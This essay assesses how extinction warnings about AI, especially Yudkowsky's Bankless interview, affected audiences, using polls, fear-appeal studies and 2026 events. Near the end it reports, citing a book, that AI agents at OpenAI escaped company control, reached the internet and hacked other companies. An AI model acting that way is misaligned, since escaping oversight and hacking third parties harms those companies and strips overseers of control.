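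*Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* reports that high school students taking courses designed by the company Kira Learning were apprehensive about AI. They had heard that it might lead to human extinction and did not want to be part of that. The writer, whose article identifies Kira as part of an investment fund's portfolio, worried that fear was driving students away from good careers. Yudkowsky would presumably be glad if a student refused to help build more powerful AI, so whether this counts as harm depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

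In May 2026 LeCun said that a "small proportion of high school students" were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction, and that this had profoundly affected their psychology (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). He gave no figures. He worried mainly that exaggerated claims would lead people to make life-altering decisions, and he urged students to go to college. Fortune (2026) also reported the remarks, including his advice to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful.

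In 2023 LeCun argued with Yudkowsky personally, but the later complaints are about warnings in general. None of them mentions the Bankless interview. By 2026 a worried student could have heard about extinction from company executives, newspapers, a bestselling book or a friend.

In the Twitter argument, LeCun likened Yudkowsky's warnings to scaremongering about an asteroid. The two men could not agree about distress because fear is purely harmful if no asteroid is coming, but if one is, people are right to be afraid and reassuring them doesn't help. Scammell and DivineMango include Yudkowsky's old essay "Feeling Rational", in which he argued that sadness is a rational response when something terrible happens.

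People who disagree with LeCun and take the danger from AI seriously can still think that some of the distress serves no purpose. Anna Salamon, another contributor to the list, agreed that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but argued that most people would do more good by working sustainably over many years than by exhausting themselves now. A third contributor, Valentine, who also took the danger seriously, wrote that people whose bodies are mobilised for an emergency are not perceiving reality accurately if nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect their survival.

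### People moved to act

"Death with Dignity" made some readers think about changing what they did. One wrote that the thought of dying soon, along with any future children, family and friends, was motivating. This reader thought that looking for a way to prevent catastrophe might be more worthwhile than a high-paid job, unless the chance of success was literally zero. Another reader asked how to help MIRI other than by doing alignment research. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested organising events and recruiting people to AI safety, and tested a volunteer by asking for five or six ways a conference could do more harm than good. The volunteer, who could program but had little experience of AI, listed seven. These readers described plans, and it is unclear from their comments whether they carried them out.

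First-hand accounts from people who changed career, donated or campaigned because of the Bankless interview are hard to find. The best-documented listeners are the hosts, who went on to make more episodes about AI. In the follow-up Q&A, Adams told Yudkowsky that he had "really opened a lot of eyes" and predicted that the crypto community would explore the subject. Three LessWrong users transcribed the interview and the Q&A, and within about two weeks someone had posted a corrected version. The transcripts helped more people find the argument, but they are not evidence that anyone new began working on the problem.

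One EA Forum user reported learning from Yudkowsky's later, several-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The user found it a more efficient introduction to his thinking than his posts, and easier to engage with, though still not very easy. They wanted him to do more interviews, with some help on public relations.

Yudkowsky himself changed course most clearly that spring. On Bankless he had dismissed hopes of a political solution. In late March 2023, about five weeks after the interview came out, TIME published his article calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was responding to an open letter that had asked for only a six-month pause. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he thought nuclear powers should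 accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Yudkowsky explained in the article that he had decided to say this because of what friends had told him: when people outside the AI industry first hear that AI might kill everyone, they say that maybe nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. The next day he told Patel that he had assumed stopping AI had no popular support, and that perhaps he had been wrong. It seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to say what ought to be done.

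Yudkowsky changed his approach to outreach because people his friends had spoken to about the danger were open to hearing about it. He did not credit the Bankless interview with this. Some of those people may have heard it, but he described them as hearing about the danger for the first time. He still told Patel that he thought everyone was going to die.

The article soon came up at a White House press briefing. On the EA Forum, one reader broke down in tears over it and echoed Yudkowsky's demand to "shut it all down". Another expected the article to alienate people. A third was frightened of AI but thought that bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be suicidal. A fourth had noticed friends and family outside the effective altruism movement growing more worried about AI over the previous few months, and wanted to hear how others had first become concerned.

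### The limits of these accounts

Yudkowsky's writing brought at least two people to tears and made at least one consider a different career, and his interview badly shook at least one of its hosts. One honest account is enough to show that a reaction occurred, but these accounts don't show how common any of the reactions was. Listeners who stopped after ten minutes, or who shrugged and went on with their day, as Hoffman said he tends to do, had little reason to write about it.

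The accounts also can't show what people would have felt or done without the interview. ChatGPT had appeared less than three months before it, and OpenAI released a more capable successor, GPT-4, three weeks after it. The open letter calling for a pause followed later in March. Someone who became anxious about AI that spring, or decided to campaign against it, might well have done so without hearing Yudkowsky.

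## What audience figures, polls and experiments show

### The size of the audience

A copy of the interview's YouTube page from September 2025, two and a half years after Bankless (2023) released the video, shows 294,537 views. The United States has roughly 265 million adults. If every view came from a different American adult, the audience would amount to

294,537 / 265,000,000 ≈ 0.11 per cent

of them, or about one adult in 900. A national poll of 1,000 people would include about one viewer, and its margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Even if the interview had persuaded every viewer, pollsters would have to question about 1.5 million people before it and another 1.5 million afterwards to detect so small a change.

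The count is only a rough guide to the audience. Some people watched twice or stopped after a minute, and many live outside the United States. Others listened on podcast apps or read the *Full Transcript*, which LessWrong users posted because the interview had "gotten a lot of traction". But even an audience ten times the count would equal only 1.1 per cent of American adults, so national polls cannot measure the interview's effect on the people who heard it.

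An effect too small for a poll to detect could still matter. To use hypothetical rates, if one viewer in a thousand had started working on alignment, a small field would have gained nearly 300 people. Almost 3,000 people would have developed serious doom anxiety if the interview had caused it in one viewer in a hundred. Any large effect on public opinion had to come through people with money or audiences of their own, such as donors, journalists, new recruits and the hosts of later broadcasts.

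Surveys of how people entered AI safety could show whether the interview recruited anyone, but none seems to have asked about it. The closest evidence is a footnote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues against leading with extinction when addressing the public. The footnote concedes that people in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggests that such people are unusual in being able to face a message about death and still work effectively. This is an impression rather than a survey result, and it leaves out anyone who heard the same warnings and wanted nothing more to do with the subject.

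### Whether the subject's time had come

A LessWrong review of *How Minds Change*, David McRaney's book about persuasion, was an early attempt to draw a lesson from the Bankless interview. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky had not expected the interview to matter much and was surprised that the hosts were willing to listen to his warning. The reviewer inferred that Yudkowsky had underestimated ordinary people.

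A commenter disagreed, and thought the reception of earlier books for the public, such as *The Alignment Problem* and *Human Compatible*, was stronger evidence that the world at large had not been interested. In the commenter's view, the hosts listened because people had become ready to hear about the subject at some point in the previous six months.

The reviewer was generalising from two hosts who had chosen to do an episode on AI. The commenter's explanation fits the order of events better, because the interview came so soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly attributes the wider rise in concern about existential risk to the increased interest and investment in AI that ChatGPT brought about. But the reviewer's and commenter's explanations are compatible, since Yudkowsky may have underestimated the public in February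 2023 because he was relying on experience from before ChatGPT.

People who missed the interview soon had many other chances to hear the argument. GPT-4 came out in March, as did the pause letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risk. The same month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. These people had the conventional standing that Yudkowsky's critics say he lacks, and newspapers around the world reported what they said.

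The attention did not last. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast episode with Nate Soares, begins by noting that people started using AI for work and school and stopped talking about the end of the world.

### Polls in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence about extinction that the researchers and executives had signed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The first question was about what the world's priorities should be and the second was about how people felt. A person can agree that governments should work on a problem without worrying about it, so the two figures don't show a rise of three points.

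YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but was 44 per cent for conservatives. A build-up of alarming messages alone should have raised concern in both groups, so the difference suggests that much of the change had to do with politics, or with which messages each group heard and from whom.

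Wording matters a good deal in such polls, and many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In a Pew survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Yudkowsky and his allies have not made Americans as a whole dismiss the danger, though some individuals may have dismissed it because of him.

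People can also worry about AI without wanting what Yudkowsky wants. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own, which is closer to Yudkowsky's fear.

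Many people who believe in the danger seem to do little about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public ranks AI well below issues like war, climate change and unemployment. They also found very few online searches for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

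### How fear appeals work

Research on fear appeals offers one explanation for why people might believe a warning and do nothing. According to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. Those who see little threat ignore the message. Those who feel threatened then judge how effective the recommended action would be. If they think it would be effective, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they may try to reduce their fear instead by avoiding the subject or finding fault with the messenger.

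Under this theory, the Bankless interview looks like a bad fear appeal, since it gave most listeners almost nothing to do. The theory's prediction has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a frightening message that doesn't convince people they can do something about the threat backfires, leaving them further from what the speaker wants than if they had never heard it. In the weak version, the message just works less well.

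*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured how far each group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour agreed with the message's advice. The overall effect was modest, at d = 0.29, which means the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.29 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message agreed with the advice more than about 61 per cent of the comparison group did. With no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

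Messages that assured people the advice would work, or that they could follow it, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did neither. These results support the weak version and count against the strong one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found that very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though that comparison used only 21 samples and was very uncertain.

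The results therefore give little support to the claim that frightening people always backfires, but they don't show that the interview worked either. About four fifths of the samples concerned health, and the messages recommended something definite, such as getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. Leaving out a sentence of reassurance is also different from telling listeners that you have no good answers. When a speaker recommends almost nothing, it is hard to say what would count as success. The effect was also larger for things people need to do only once (0.43) than for things they must keep doing (0.21), and a career in alignment is an extreme case of the latter.

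Messages that didn't backfire may still have distressed people, because Tannenbaum and colleagues used "backfire" to mean moving away from the recommended action, not lasting anxiety. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00, a large effect and more than three times the small average effect on persuasion across all the samples.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

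*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

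In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points on that scale, but the evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as likelier than existential ones regardless of what they had read. This is evidence against the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. The experiments are relevant to Yudkowsky's interview mainly because they show that even a minute or two of reading can shift beliefs slightly in the intended direction. They did not test the effect of listening to an eccentric speaker despair for an hour and a half.

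Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

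That is a warning to anyone who hopes to start a mass movement by talking about extinction. But the method only ranks messages against each other. The theme ranked last of six might still move some people to act, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. A single sentence also leaves no room to explain why AI might kill everyone, which is the part of the argument most people have never heard. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and were arguing for a strategy based on everyday harms.

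They also explained the result with terror management theory, the theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death. On that basis, they predicted that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch the public's attention but that most people would then dismiss it. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should make a fear appeal more or less effective, and none held up. Existential risk may have done badly for a simpler reason, such as seeming remote compared with losing a job.

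*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the study that most closely matches the interview. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he had written with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher there, for about 35, and took questions for 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded.

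The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose between wide ranges and the median moved up by one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. These figures fit a commenter's guess, in the discussion of *How Minds Change*, that people who already knew the arguments would be the hardest to move, though the groups are tiny.

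An hour of blunt argument can persuade newcomers, at least for the evening. Several things limit what this shows about Bankless. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction and started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, while the Bankless hosts did not know enough to argue. There was no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone who found the talk alienating may have been among them. Kestin and Soares did not measure distress or ask what people went on to do.

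None of these four studies tested a long interview with a speaker who expects to fail. Together, they suggest that the interview more likely persuaded some listeners than turned most of them against its message. They offer much weaker evidence that the persuaded listeners then acted.

### The book and the Coxon post

The largest audiences for blunt warnings came later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and immediately became a bestseller. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had all praised the book, and that a congressman had held it up in the House. The book's title makes much the same claim as the title of the Bankless episode, so the claim evidently did not prevent mainstream success.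 But the book also had a co-author, careful editing and famous endorsers, and its readers had lived with chatbots for nearly three years.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg considered nearly identical, got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million.

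Three similar warnings from insiders on the same site had audiences of very different sizes, which suggests that bluntness did not make the difference. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so 100 million views means far fewer than 100 million readers. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, and it can start because of a detail as trivial as which accounts share a post first.

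AI had also changed. Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control, reached the internet and hacked other companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The Bankless audience in 2023 had to imagine an AI escaping its makers' control, but by September 2026 Coxon's readers had a reported case.

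Coxon's colleagues also backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". An estimate far below Yudkowsky's was enough to alarm Cruz, so the episode supports plain speaking by insiders more than it supports messages of near-certain extinction or despair.

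Even this much attention may have changed opinion less than it seems. In the Quinnipiac poll at the end of September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the result in March. The question was about daily life, so it may have missed a change in people's fear of extinction.

One reader's account suggests that a warning might introduce the idea of AI risk years before events make it feel real. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum user recalls being "freaked out" in 2022 by Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that alignment will fail. The list seemed intellectually convincing but not very real, and the reader did little about it. The reader later found more moderate writers more persuasive and the 2025 book disappointing. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 finally made the danger feel real.

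A sceptic could reply that people would have thought AI dangerous anyway. A commenter on *the ai people have been right a lot* pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* had made the idea familiar long before, and suggested that recent progress alone might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak up about it, even without an AI safety movement. Films could hardly have supplied the detailed arguments about training and goals, but few people seem to need those to worry.

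Officials may need to hear the case from people they already have reason to respect. *Today might be my last birthday* describes how a campaigner against superintelligence used to think governments were hopeless, but now finds that some people in them will listen to scientists. It credits the extinction statement, the endorsements for the book and Hinton's Nobel Prize. In each case the help came from people officials had reason to respect, and hardly any of them were speaking alongside Yudkowsky in February 2023.
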